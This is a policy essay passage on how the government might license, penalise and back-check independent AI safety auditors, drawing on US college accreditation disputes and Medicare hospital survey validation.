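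*ABA Accreditation Decision Could Hurt Student Veterans* (Blake, 2026) reports that higher education groups warn derecognition would stop veterans from using GI Bill benefits at any law school. The benefits cover law courses only if a recognised accreditor that specialises in legal education has approved them. According to Veterans Education Success' *Background on the Protect the GI Bill Act*, this requirement took effect in August 2021 and was meant to protect veterans from law degrees that would not let them take a bar exam. The requirement also made every veteran's law school benefits depend on a single accreditor.

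The warning is right about the eventual effect, but the cut-off need not be immediate. The 18-month rule that Congress wrote for ACICS is still in force in the U.S. Code, under *Disapproval of courses*. It says the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) "may" continue to treat the courses as approved, so the rule would help veterans only if the VA chose to use it.

Eighteen months is also too short to cover a three-year law degree. If Kent ended recognition on 23 December 2026 and the decision took effect that day, the extension would run out in June 2028. A veteran who started law school in autumn 2025 would normally have finished by then, but one who started in autumn 2026 would have a year left. An appeal to the Secretary would delay the end of the extension.

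A waiver in the U.S. Code's *Approval of nonaccredited courses* would do little to help law schools. It applies only where the institution has no recognised accreditor and the course has not met the requirement at any time in the previous two years. Most law schools belong to universities that have a recognised accreditor, and ABA-approved courses have met the requirement until now.

Most law students would keep their federal student loans, because their university's accreditation qualifies them. Independent law schools are more exposed, and the ABA Journal reports that they are hurrying to protect their students' access to loans. New York Law School is already safe, because the Middle States Commission on Higher Education has accredited it since April 2025. Having a second accreditor makes losing the first much less damaging.

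These cases suggest that a government should list every benefit that depends on a status before withdrawing that status, and preferably before attaching the benefits to it. Each added benefit may be sensible on its own, as the GI Bill rule was, but it gives the next official another reason not to withdraw the status.

### When one of three auditors fails

ACICS accredited about 4% of American colleges when the Department first acted against it. An AI auditor could easily have a much larger share of its market. If three licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) each examined two of six developers, revoking one licence would leave a third of the developers without an auditor.

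Under the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives, the government could fine a very large developer up to $1 million a day for not having a licensed IVO. A developer that took 60 days to find a new IVO could owe $60 million. The bill gives developers one year before they must retain an IVO, but this delay applies only once. The July text contains no grace period for a developer whose IVO later loses its licence.

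Federal officials could decline to seek a fine, but state attorneys general who opt in to receive IVOs' reports could still sue, and they might be less forgiving. The Under Secretary could try to create a grace period by regulation, though a court might rule that an official cannot suspend a duty that Congress wrote into the statute. Congress would do better to create the grace period itself, as it did for colleges.

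Without one, a developer could truthfully tell the Under Secretary that revoking its auditor's licence would force the developer to break the law. An auditor with a third of the market would know that this argument is persuasive.

To prevent hesitation, the July text makes revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary finds, for example, that an IVO's methods are obsolete. But the Under Secretary decides whether to make that finding, and an official who dreads the consequences can ask for more evidence or open another inquiry. Compulsory penalties may therefore delay the finding, especially when the law provides no milder penalty.

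### Working through a revocation

Suppose auditor A has examined two developers for two years and written a report on each every six months, eight in all. The Under Secretary then discovers that A's hidden safety tests had leaked to both developers before A used them, and revokes A's licence. The favourable reports are no longer evidence that the developers' models are safe, and nobody knows whether the models are dangerous.

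Auditors B and C should re-examine the latest report on each developer first, because it covers the models people are using now. The six older reports matter mainly where the latest one relied on them. The July text would let the Under Secretary order this work but does not specify who pays for it. Auditor A has just lost its income and may be unable to pay. Each auditor could post a bond when it receives its licence, or the developers' levy could cover the cost.

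B and C may not have enough staff to take over A's clients. If each auditor has 40 people working on two developers, B and C would each need 20 more to take on one of those clients. The most obvious recruits are A's former employees. Many may be good at their jobs, but they should not re-examine their own reports.

Under the July text, the two developers' models would stay on the market. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and an initial order would last at most 45 days. Withdrawing all the models would cut off users and businesses that depend on them, without any evidence that the models are unsafe. But if the developers could still release new models, the public would be relying on an auditor that the government had just discredited.

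The Department's conditions for ACICS colleges suggest a compromise, in which the developers continue their existing business but cannot make major changes. A timetable might look like this:

| Time since revocation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | A hands over its records. The developers keep their current models available, but cannot release new ones or weaken safeguards without the government's permission |
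| By day 14 | Government testers attack the safeguards against the most serious misuse |
| By day 30 | Each developer has a contract with B or C |
| By day 90 | B and C report on whether A's latest findings hold up |
| By day 180 | B and C complete their own full assessments, and the restrictions end if the results are good |

These periods are guesses, and they assume that B and C can hire quickly. Still, 18 months would be far too long, because at the bill's minimum reporting rate a developer would miss three reports in that time and might replace its models more than once.

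The freeze on new releases would be expensive for the developers. If they had chosen A themselves, that cost would be useful, because it gives every developer a reason to avoid an auditor that might lose its licence. But if a public body had assigned A by lot, the developers would lose money because of someone else's mistake. In that case, the government should let B and C clear urgent releases first, without waiting for the full assessment.

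### Smaller penalties

An auditor weighs both the severity and the likelihood of a penalty. Suppose revocation would cost an auditor $12 million in annual income, but the auditor sees only a 1% chance of it after a serious failure. The expected cost in the first year is $120,000. A $1 million fine that the auditor considers 50% likely has an expected cost of $500,000, so the smaller penalty deters more.

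Veterans' education law has graduated penalties. When an accreditor sanctions a college, the state agency that approves courses for the GI Bill can recommend a public warning, stop new veterans from enrolling, or end approval for all veterans. If it stops new enrolments, it can exempt current students. The VA must issue guidelines to keep penalties proportionate.

For AI auditors, the mildest penalty could be an order to repeat a faulty assessment without charge. The next could be a fine or a ban on one type of test. An auditor banned from biological weapons testing because its testers were poor could still review a company's governance. Congress would have to add fines for IVOs to the July text.

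Officials may keep choosing the mildest penalty. Accreditors can already get their 12-month deadlines extended, and an AI auditor could ask for the same. To discourage this leniency, the law could require a heavier penalty for a second serious failure within two years, unless the Under Secretary publishes reasons for an exception.

A ban on new clients, like the one on NACCAS, would be a weak penalty for an AI auditor. If all six developers already have auditors, an auditor loses little by being unable to sign new clients. The ban would also leave fewer auditors able to take over a failed competitor's clients. It would work better in a growing market, or if auditors regularly rotated between developers and so had to win new work.

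The effect of a growth limit depends on how an organisation earns money. ITT needed a steady supply of new students and closed within weeks of losing federal aid for them, while NACCAS can keep collecting dues from its existing members. A regulator should check an auditor's contracts before assuming that a limit on new work is mild or severe.

### Standby auditors and the transfer of records

Each developer could keep a standby auditor, much as New York Law School has a second accreditor. The standby would have a signed contract, staff with security clearance and secure access to the developer's systems. It would also do a small part of the audit every year so that its staff knew the models. If the main auditor lost its licence, the standby could start within days.

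If this cost 10% of a $4 million audit, six developers would pay $2.4 million a year between them, which is cheap compared with even a few days of fines. But if B is the standby for four developers and has enough staff to take on only one, the arrangement will fail when it is needed. A government body such as CAISI could provide emergency testing, but it would also need spare staff.

The public body that assigns auditors, not the developer, should decide when the standby takes over. If developers could switch whenever they liked, they could threaten a strict auditor with immediate replacement.

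A replacement auditor also needs its predecessor's records. Under the July text, the IVO and the developer must each keep unredacted reports and supporting materials for at least five years. But the text does not cover an IVO that closes, as ACICS did. The developer's copy is a poor substitute because the successor would rely on the examined company for evidence. Giving the developer the auditor's hidden tests would also be a serious mistake.

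Auditors should therefore deposit their records, including test questions, raw results and notes on borderline decisions, with the government or a secure archive when they submit each report. Collecting the records after revocation would be risky, because by then the auditor may have lost its staff or be unwilling to help. The deposited records would give thieves another target, so the most dangerous material might have to stay in a classified system.

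### Automatic triggers

Another way to overcome hesitation is to decide in advance which events will lead to a penalty, as the rules for veterans' benefits do. Some courses normally qualify for GI Bill benefits automatically, but the U.S. Code removes automatic approval if formal notices from the college's accreditor show that the college is at risk of losing its accreditation. A college can therefore lose automatic approval while it is still accredited.

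A trigger of this kind depends on the accreditor acting promptly, and an accreditor that knows a formal notice will endanger students' benefits may delay sending it. Officials may also wait for the final decision. The VA advised state agencies to take no action while a school was on a path to losing accreditation but still had it. According to Veterans Education Success' *VA and SAAs Should Act on Early Warning Signs*, California's agency risked losing its VA contract, so it restored GI Bill eligibility to a law school that the ABA had placed on such a path.

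Where possible, measured performance should trigger sanctions on AI auditors. For example, an auditor that missed three of five serious weaknesses in its annual case files could automatically need a second auditor to co-sign its reports until it passed a new set of files.

Automatic revocation would be harder to defend, because a single bad result might come from an unusual set of cases and nobody would have prepared for the auditor's clients to lose their auditor. A better trigger would start a public review with a deadline and impose a temporary limit. The Under Secretary would then have to give reasons for lifting the limit, whereas today an official who does nothing often doesn't have to explain why.

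### Whether immunity removes the remaining pressure

Lawsuits could give auditors a reason to be careful even if officials hesitate to revoke licences, but the FRONTIER Act's July text removes most of that pressure when a model causes a catastrophe. Its immunity covers any IVO that had a licence when it assessed the model. The IVO would keep that protection even if the Under Secretary later revoked its licence because the assessment was careless.

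Victims could still sue only for wilful misconduct, which the bill defines by borrowing from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. They would have to prove that the IVO acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of a risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. An auditor that skipped half its tests to save money might escape liability, because cutting costs may not count as a wrongful purpose.

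Evidence would also be hard to obtain. Victims could not demand the IVO's documents until the IVO had been given a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court had ruled on any such request. Developers could redact the public version of the IVO's report, and the versions sent to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Without a whistleblower, victims might never learn enough to show wilful misconduct.

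The case for immunity is that few auditors would enter the market without it. Suppose an auditor has an annual income of $12 million and three clients, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe for which a court would order the auditor to pay $100 million. The expected cost is $300,000 a year, or 2.5% of income, which the auditor could afford. But a single judgment would exceed eight years' income and bankrupt the firm. An insurer might charge far more than $300,000 to cover this risk, or refuse to cover it.

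A small auditor also cannot pay more than it has. If it owns $3 million in assets, a $100 million judgment and a $1 billion judgment would affect its owners in much the same way. Unlimited liability would therefore put off large, established firms with a lot to lose, while making small ones little more careful, which is a reasonable argument for capping liability.

Congress could cap an auditor's liability for gross negligence at three years of fees from the client concerned. If the fees were $4 million a year, the cap would be $12 million. That would give the auditor a good reason to be careful, and insurers could cover much of the risk because they would know their maximum payout. The auditor should also have to pay when a re-examination reveals gross negligence before anyone has been hurt, because liability that depends on a catastrophe may not affect an auditor for decades.

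The immunity is also poorly targeted, because it covers losses from catastrophes and so mainly protects auditors that approved dangerous models. If no catastrophe had happened, a developer could still sue an auditor whose unfavourable report drove away customers. The auditor might have other defences, but a small firm could run out of money before a court accepted them. Congress should protect auditors from lawsuits over honest unfavourable findings, since a developer's threat to sue could make an auditor lenient long before any official considered its licence.

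## Political control of the advisory committee

Officials who can be too slow to act against a bad examiner can also threaten a good one for political reasons. The recognition system allows this because an administration fills a third of NACIQI's seats and controls the staff's advice, the final decision and the regulations. Since 2025 the Trump administration has used all of these powers to change accreditation. Its supporters think that accreditors had become political themselves and that reform was overdue.

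### Congress closes one committee and builds another

There had been a political fight over NACIQI before. Under Margaret Spellings, the Department of Education pressed accreditors for better evidence of results, and colleges complained that it was using recognition reviews as well as regulations to do so. The 2008 Act ended every committee member's term on the day it became law. It also barred new appointments until after 31 January 2009, so George W. Bush's administration, which ended that month, could not fill the new seats.

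The rebuilt committee did not meet until December 2010, so the Department had no outside advice on accreditors for more than two years. AI developers could release several generations of models in that time. If Congress replaces a committee on AI auditors, it should keep the old one until the new one can meet.

### A new chair and new members

In February 2025 the committee's chair, a Republican appointee, resigned. A career official told members that the vice-chair, Zakiya Smith Ellis, whom Senate Democrats had appointed, would serve out the term. In June the Department postponed the July meeting without consulting her, although under the Act the chair calls meetings. It then declared her appointment as chair a mistake, according to *Education Dept Claims Advisory Committee Chair's Appointment Was "Erroneous"* (2025), an article on Republic Report, a website critical of the administration.

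The July agenda had included the Middle States Commission on Higher Education, which accredits Columbia University. The day before the postponement, the Department had written to Middle States to say that Columbia had broken anti-discrimination law. An unnamed official denied that the delay was political. Michael Poliakoff, a committee member who leads a conservative higher education group, said he feared "governmental capture" of private accreditors.

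The delay mattered because six members' terms ended on 30 September, all in seats the Secretary fills. The new October date fell during a federal government shutdown, and the committee did not meet until December. By then Secretary Linda McMahon had filled five of the six seats. The U.S. Department of Education announced appointees including Jay Greene of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank; Steven Taylor of Stand Together Trust, which funds policy reform; and Joshua Figueira, a lawyer at Brigham Young University–Idaho. CHEA (2025) also lists Adam Kissel. Betsy DeVos, the Secretary in Trump's first term, had chosen four of the six departing members, so the turnover changed the balance between the parties less than it might seem.

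Greene then stood for chair against Smith Ellis. *Advisory Committee on Accreditation Reconvenes, Turns Political*, from NAICU, an association of private colleges, calls Smith Ellis's nomination a surprise. Republic Report's *NACIQI Members Stalemate on Picking New Chair* (2025) says that three Republican appointees supported Smith Ellis in a vote that tied 8–8, and that Greene won 8–7 after a recess, when one of the three, Jennifer Blum, abstained. The Department had seated members by the party that appointed them, which member Robert Shireman called "extreme partisanship".

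The Department later removed Figueira, who had not voted for Greene. Briefly's *ED removes NACIQI member who voted against chair* quotes Shireman pointing out the coincidence to Greene at the next meeting. David Barker, a senior Department official, defended the Secretary's broad discretion to make sure the committee could "support the department's priorities".

The timing suggests punishment but does not prove it. Barker's defence is troubling even if the removal had another cause, because members who must support the Department's priorities cannot give it independent advice. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs outside committees that advise the government, requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by whoever appoints the members. But section 114 does not restrict removals, and Figueira was removed less than a year into a six-year term. Courts usually let officials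 remove people they appoint, even before a fixed term ends.

### Seven votes against the psychology accreditor

In September 2026 the committee considered two accreditors that conservatives had accused of bias. The Department's staff had recommended renewing the recognition of one of them, the American Psychological Association's Commission on Accreditation.

Moody reports that Jewish advocacy groups, professors in accredited programmes and private practitioners told the committee that the accreditor had let antisemitism go unchecked. Several cited a doctoral programme at George Washington University that had put two Jewish students on remediation plans in 2022 after they complained about a guest lecture they considered antisemitic. Other speakers, including supporters of conversion therapy, objected to what they called "gender ideology".

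Committee members also criticised "decolonial therapy", which examines how colonialism and racism affect mental health. Its critics say it treats Jewish identity as a disorder and brings politics into treatment. Kissel wanted to deny recognition outright and blamed the association for a "broken" profession.

Aaron Joyce, the association's head of accreditation, condemned antisemitism but said some complaints concerned the wider association, over which the commission had no authority. The commission had already asked George Washington University for a special report, and Joyce promised to review the allegations against other programmes. Roslyn Clark Artis, a committee member and college president, called denial "draconian". Smith Ellis asked why close monitoring would not be enough.

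Taylor proposed suspension instead, arguing that it would shock the system and preserve the Department's leverage. The committee agreed by 7 votes to 4. Seven is fewer than half of its 18 seats, so attendance can matter as much as appointments.

The committee had good reason to ask whether an accreditor was ignoring discrimination. But the George Washington case is evidence about only one programme. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026, in Hebrew) reports that the accreditor covers more than 1,300 programmes and that the suspension would last a year. Before recommending a penalty, the committee could have asked for a sample of the accreditor's files on discrimination complaints, which would have shown whether it handled them badly in general.

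Nicholas Kent makes the final decision. In early November the Department was still considering the suspension, according to *House Report Documents Widespread Antisemitism at American Psychological Association* (Coleman, 2026), published on a conservative website. That week a report by House Republicans, citing internal emails, accused the association of dismissing Jewish psychologists' concerns. The association rejected the findings (Dolan, 2026, *House Republicans accuse the American Psychological Association of tolerating antisemitism*). The report adds to the evidence about the association, but Kent still has to decide whether the accrediting commission met the federal criteria.

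### Deadlock over the law school accreditor

The day before the psychology vote, the committee spent seven hours on the American Bar Association's accreditation council. The staff had advised denying the council recognition. In *Accreditor Panel Tables Vote on ABA Recognition*, Blake (2026) reports two of the staff's objections.

One dispute concerned the council's standard on diversity, equity and inclusion. The staff said the standard violated the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against considering race in admissions and that the council had been slow to change it. The council replied that the Biden administration had told it no change was necessary. The council began amending the standard after Trump took office and repealed it two weeks before the hearing.

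The deadlock was caused by the other objection, that the council was not "separate and independent" from the wider association. The council's bylaws require it to consult the association's House of Delegates on policy changes. Department officials and some committee members also objected that the association approves the members of the council's voting panel and handles its invoices.

Most committee members agreed that the council was not independent enough, but they disagreed about the remedy. Blum, a House Republican appointee, proposed giving it 12 months to separate, because she doubted that ending recognition would bring about the separation. Others wanted to deny recognition immediately. Sixteen members attended. After one who favoured denial left, the committee postponed the vote. The next day it declined to take a position, according to Law360's *Ed. Dept. Committee Sidesteps ABA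 Accreditation Issue*.

Blum's proposal is some evidence that having several bodies appoint the committee works, since a Republican appointee resisted what a Republican administration wanted. But the tied vote did not protect the accreditor, because Kent will decide with a recommendation from his own department's staff and none from the committee.

### Ideological tests or a correction?

Kent has accused accreditors of ignoring poor student results, raising costs and putting divisive diversity rules ahead of skills. In December 2025 he told the committee that accreditors should prioritise graduation rates, academic rigour, earnings and debt. *'Buckle Up'* (Moody, 2025) reports that an executive order in April 2025 had already threatened accreditors' recognition over diversity requirements. The College Fix's *American Psychological Association may lose accreditation over antisemitism, but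 rot goes deeper* (2026) makes a similar case against the association, based on an article by two scholars who object to its left-wing activism.

Critics say the administration is itself applying an ideological test. Balls and Strikes' *How the Trump White House Is Trying to Bring the Legal Profession to Heel* (2026) argues that the administration wants to stop law schools from teaching things conservatives dislike. In Law360 Pulse's *Legal Ed Faces Uncertain Future Amid ABA Accreditor Fight*, experts said that politics seemed to overshadow substance at the hearing.

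The administration is right that accreditors imposed contested values. A law school that needed the council's approval could not ignore the council's diversity standard, whatever the school's own views. But the October rule makes accreditors consider intellectual diversity, which is also a contested value, and one the government chose.

The charge of neglecting results is weaker against the law school council than against most accreditors. Since 2019 the council has required at least 75% of a school's graduates who take a bar exam to pass within two years. Its outgoing chair, Daniel Thies, says in an interview (Conway, 2026, *What Is the Future of Law School Accreditation?*) that nine law schools closed or lost accreditation after the council acted against them. Few accreditors could name as many, though Thies was defending his own organisation and some of those schools might have closed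 anyway.

Kent's decisions offer a rough test of political motive. In July the committee voted 9–3 to deny recognition to the cosmetology accreditor NACCAS (Blake, 2026, *NACIQI Recommends Denial of Recognition for Cosmetology Accreditor*), but Kent gave it 12 months to improve. Blum wanted the same period for the law school council. If Kent refuses, he should explain why the council's failings are worse than NACCAS's or less likely to be corrected.

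### What a threat can achieve

An administration can get much of what it wants from an accreditor without withdrawing recognition. For example, the ABA's law school council hoped that repealing its diversity standard would help it stay recognised, according to Law360's *ABA Law School Accrediting Arm Repeals Diversity Standard*.

Other parts of government have added to the pressure. The attorney general of Texas opened an antitrust investigation in late September (Blake, 2026, *The GOP Is Going After the ABA. But Why?*). On 7 October the Justice Department objected that the council's preference for full-time teachers over part-time adjuncts restricted competition and raised costs. On 13 November the council voted to loosen several standards (Greenberg, 2026, *ABA Votes to Loosen Law School Accreditation Standards*). The changes eased the rules on adjuncts, cut the required classroom credits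 and let schools admit more students without a bachelor's degree (Farrington, 2026, *ABA Council Loosens Law School Rules On Adjuncts, Classroom Credits*).

These changes may be good ones, since adjuncts cost less and many are practising lawyers. The council also says it wants to reduce costs, and it may have been planning the changes before the letter arrived. But outsiders can no longer easily tell whether the council changed its standards because they were wrong or because it was afraid.

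### A licence as leverage over AI companies

An AI auditor would be easier to intimidate than the law school council because it would probably be smaller and have fewer allies. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an auditor can have its licence revoked if it is no longer independent of the AI industry, and nearly every auditor will hire people who have worked for developers. An official could overlook such hires at a friendly auditor but cite them to open an inquiry into one that had criticised a favoured company.

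The inquiry would harm the auditor even if it found nothing. If it occupied four of the auditor's 40 staff for six months, at $250,000 a year each, it would cost $500,000 in salaries. The auditor might soften one report to avoid that expense.

An official could also use the auditor to pressure a developer. Suppose the White House dislikes how a company's chatbot answers questions about immigration. Those answers have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so the auditor has no reason to examine them. But a very large developer needs a licensed auditor, and an official could hint that the auditor's licence would be safer if the chatbot's answers changed. The developer might give in without anyone issuing an order that a court could review.

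This danger grows with the consequences of an audit. If a developer needed an auditor's approval to release a model, whoever controlled the auditor's licence could hold up the release.

### How industry could take the same seats

Developers could also influence a committee in their favour, and might attract less attention than a president does. A committee full of people with ties to developers could approve weak methods without corruption, because its members would share the industry's assumptions about which risks are realistic.

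Existing auditors would instead want to keep out new competitors. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from antitrust law, because the state had not actively supervised it. A committee of established auditors could likewise exclude newcomers by requiring experience that only established auditors have.

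NACIQI also has members from the sector it oversees. Blum, for example, is an education lawyer and former executive of a for-profit college company. Such ties are hard to avoid on a committee of experts, and Blum's position on the law school council suggests that they do not determine how a member votes.

### Which safeguards would hold

No single safeguard deals with pressure from both politicians and companies.

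| Safeguard | What it makes harder | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment by several bodies | One official choosing the whole committee | Members vote by party or deadlock |
| Staggered terms | Replacing many members at once | The appointing official removes members early |
| Technical qualifications | Giving seats to unqualified allies | The qualified candidates mostly come from developers |
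| Conflict rules | Members judging their clients, rivals or investments | Officials grant waivers, or too few members remain |
| Written reasons | Treating similar auditors differently | Officials find acceptable reasons for a political decision |
| Criteria fixed in statute | Inventing a new demand for one auditor | The criteria are vague or become obsolete |
| Court review | Ignoring the law or the evidence | The ruling comes after the auditor has lost its clients |

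Congress should first protect members from removal, because staggered terms and multiple appointing bodies do little if members can be removed at will. It could allow removal only for misconduct, neglect or an undisclosed conflict of interest, and require a published explanation. The Supreme Court has limited Congress's power to stop the president from removing officials who exercise executive power. Protection for members who only give advice should be easier to defend, but a court could still reject it.

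Staggered terms work best when they expire one at a time. If one of the Secretary's six seats on NACIQI came open each year, a new Secretary would fill four of them over a presidential term instead of all six at once. An AI committee should also have an odd number of seats, to make ties less common, and its members should be able to call a meeting if officials try to postpone one.

An advisory committee needs enough members to function after those with conflicts of interest step aside. Suppose four members of a nine-person committee have financial ties to developers, and the committee has to decide whether a cheaper safety test is acceptable. All four should step aside, leaving five, so three votes would settle a question that affects the whole industry. Substitute members from universities or national laboratories would help. Federal law lets officials waive some conflicts when they need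 an adviser's expertise, and an AI committee should publish every waiver before the member votes.

Written reasons take little work to produce, and they become more useful as cases accumulate. An auditor threatened with losing its licence for hiring a developer's former employee could point to three others that had done the same without penalty. Requiring officials to publish each decision in the same format would make such unequal treatment harder to hide.

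Statutory criteria should list the abilities an auditor must demonstrate, such as finding known weaknesses in a test system, without naming a particular test that may soon be obsolete. They should also state that a model's political opinions are not grounds for granting or revoking an auditor's licence. Courts would then have definite criteria to enforce. Since 2024, courts have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, though they still give officials considerable latitude on technical facts.

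The Constitution also offers some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not use regulatory threats to punish or suppress speech they dislike. An auditor could rely on that decision if officials threatened it over a critical report. But the auditor would have to prove why they acted, and a small firm might not survive long enough to do so.

### What insulation costs

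Voters should have some say over accreditors that control access to public money. Trump called accreditation his "secret weapon" against what he saw as left-wing bias in colleges. A committee that could block any change for six years would let unelected members overrule an elected government, and voters could not quickly replace them if they were wrong.

The problem would be worse in AI, where a committee appointed this year could be working with outdated ideas in two years. The committee might also demand so much certainty that no auditor qualified, and so stop useful models from reaching the public.

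Elected officials should decide how much risk is acceptable, through public rules that apply to every developer. The committee should advise on narrower questions, such as whether a particular auditor can measure that risk. A new administration could then tighten or loosen the rules for everyone without choosing which auditor to punish. The July text of the FRONTIER Act blurs this division by having auditors weigh a model's benefits against its dangers.

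### Why the committee can only advise

Congress could not make NACIQI's votes binding without changing how its members are appointed. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that congressional leaders may not appoint people who exercise executive power. Those leaders choose 12 of NACIQI's 18 members, which limits the Secretary's influence but also means the committee can only advise. An AI committee appointed the same way would also be limited to advising.

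An expert committee can have binding power if an accountable official controls it. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a task force whose recommendations determine which preventive health services insurers must cover without charge, because the Secretary of Health and Human Services can remove its members at will and block its recommendations. An AI committee with binding power would probably need similar supervision and would lose much of its independence as a result.

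Separate limits apply when the government gives power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it allowed private coal boards to propose prices because a government commission could approve or change them. In 2025, it used similar reasoning to allow a private company to help run telephone subsidies, supervised by the Federal Communications Commission.

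In 2024, a federal judge dismissed Florida's lawsuit arguing that Congress had unlawfully handed power to private college accreditors. Auditors licensed under the July text should also be fairly safe from such a challenge, since they report their findings and leave enforcement to the government. A law that let a private auditor ban a model would be more vulnerable, particularly if the developer could not ask a public official to review the decision.

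Congress could still make a committee's advice harder to ignore. It could give the Under Secretary 30 days to follow a recommendation or publish reasons for rejecting it. After a tie, the committee would publish the arguments on both sides, and the Under Secretary would have to answer them. If the auditor went to court, a judge could compare those answers with the statute and with how the Under Secretary had treated other auditors.

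## Checking the examiners: lessons from hospitals and financial audit

A committee can give good advice about an examiner only if it has good evidence of the examiner's work. The most direct evidence is a back-check, where someone else independently examines a sample of the cases the examiner has passed. The Department of Education does very little of this before it recognises a college accreditor. For decades, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, repeated some surveys of accredited hospitals, and a board that Congress created inspects the work of companies' financial auditors.

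### Accreditors that pick their own evidence

The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Department of Education’s Recognition and Oversight of Accrediting Agencies* (2018) examined how the Department's staff had reviewed five accreditors. The staff typically let each accreditor choose which colleges to submit as evidence that it applied its standards properly. An accreditor of any size could submit files on as few as two colleges, or just one before 2015.

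The Inspector General counted a file as complete if it had the college's self-study, the visiting team's report and the accreditor's decision letter. The Council on Occupational Education, which accredited 388 schools, supplied two complete files. The Higher Learning Commission supplied five for its 946 colleges, and Middle States supplied none for its 473. (The review leaves names out of this comparison, but the numbers of schools identify the accreditors.)

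Suppose an accreditor with 388 schools has reviewed 40 of them badly. If staff drew two files at random, they would have about a 20% chance of seeing at least one bad review. With 16 files, the chance would be more than 80%. If the accreditor picked the files, the chance might be close to zero however many it sent.

The staff group's director and analysts did not think this was a significant risk. One analyst expected systemic problems to show up whichever colleges the accreditor chose. But a case in the Inspector General's review suggests otherwise. In 2016 the staff themselves asked several accreditors for their files on campuses owned by Corinthian, the failed for-profit chain. One accreditor's files did not show that it had monitored the campuses effectively, and the staff recommended ending its recognition.

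Between reviews, the staff looked into an accreditor only after a complaint, lawsuit, news story or tip. Otherwise, they might have no contact with it for five years. They did not monitor one accreditor in the 15 months after it first gained recognition. The group had six analysts, each responsible for about ten accreditors, and no written procedures for deciding how much evidence was enough.

The Department replied that it could not simply pick colleges itself, because many would not have had a full review during the period in question. It also said that some applications were already very long. The Inspector General answered convincingly that staff could choose from a list of recently reviewed colleges, and that asking for specific files might reduce the paperwork, since one accreditor had sent 16 complete files without being told how many to send. The Department did concede that it should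 read more files and make random spot checks.

A later report on the ACICS case by the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General recommended that more than one layer of experts review each accreditor, to guard against subjective judgements. The October 2026 rule removes documentation requirements that the Department considers unnecessary, so it matters even more who selects the documents that remain.

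Reading randomly chosen files would still be a limited check, because staff would see only the accreditor's own account of a college. If a visiting team overlooked bad teaching, it would not have written it down. To find that kind of error, a second team would have to visit the college.

### Repeat surveys of hospitals

A hospital must meet federal health and safety conditions to receive Medicare payments. It can be inspected by a state agency or use a private accreditor that Medicare has approved. Healthcare Dive reports that nine in ten hospitals use an accreditor, which typically surveys them about every three years.

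Since 1972 the law has required the government to validate hospital accreditors' surveys and report the results to Congress. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, explains its method in the *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). State inspectors carried out full surveys of a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS then compared the two sets of findings. If the state found that a hospital had failed an entire Medicare condition and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable, CMS counted the accreditor's survey as a miss.

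The disparity rate is

number of surveys with at least one miss ÷ number of repeat surveys.

| Hospitals, all accreditors | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 (to 4 March) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat surveys | 99 | 40 |
| State found a serious deficiency | 48 | 19 |
| Accreditor had missed at least one | 42 | 18 |
| Disparity rate | 42% | 45% |

The formula understates how often accreditors missed serious deficiencies, because its denominator includes hospitals where the state found none. Of the 48 hospitals with a serious deficiency in 2019, accreditors missed at least one such deficiency at 42 (88%).

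The rate may also make accreditors look worse than they are. An accreditor that found three out of four serious deficiencies got no credit for the three. Conditions at a hospital could change in the weeks between the accreditor's survey and the state's, and state inspectors make mistakes too. Many of the missed deficiencies involved the building, such as its sprinklers and fire barriers, rather than patient care. The disparity rate for home health agencies, which treat patients in their own homes, was only 8% in 2019.

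Small samples were another problem. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, had a disparity rate of 100% for psychiatric hospitals in 2020, based on five surveys. In all five, some of its findings had matched the state's.

Even so, the repeat surveys revealed problems that CMS's other measures had missed. From 2017 to 2019, accreditors' average scores on those measures ranged from 85% to 99%. But the measures covered such things as whether accreditors sent letters on time and kept a database up to date, and CMS later acknowledged that the measures did not assess how well accreditors judged hospitals.

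Publishing the disparity rates did not solve the problem. The hospital rate was 47% in 2018, and CMS described its 2019 findings as consistent with earlier reports. The repeat surveys had more immediate consequences for hospitals than for accreditors. A hospital with a serious deficiency came under state supervision until it fixed the deficiency, and could lose its place in Medicare if it didn't, while the accreditor generally kept its approval.

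### Do better inspections save patients?

A high disparity rate shows that an accreditor missed breaches of the rules, but not that its hospitals are more dangerous. A 2018 study by Miranda Lam and colleagues in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, compared patients' outcomes directly. It covered more than four million Medicare patients at about 4,400 US hospitals. Roughly three-quarters of the hospitals had private accreditation, and the rest relied on state inspection.

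Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at state-surveyed hospitals. The difference did not meet the study's own threshold for statistical significance. Across six types of surgery, the death rate was 2.4% at both groups of hospitals. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients, but patients rated state-surveyed hospitals slightly higher.

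State-surveyed hospitals tend to be smaller and more rural, and although the study adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, it could not remove them all. It also had no group of uninspected hospitals, so it cannot show whether inspection helps. It does suggest that the kind of examiner a hospital uses makes little difference to patients, even though accreditors often miss things that state inspectors find. This may be because many of the missed deficiencies have little effect on whether patients survive. For example, a broken fire barrier matters when there is a fire, but few hospitals have fires.

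An AI back-check could have the same weakness. If it repeats tests that have little to do with real harm, it will measure only how accurately the auditor ran them. The body running the back-check should therefore compare audit findings with later incidents to learn which tests predict them.

### Medicare switches to watching

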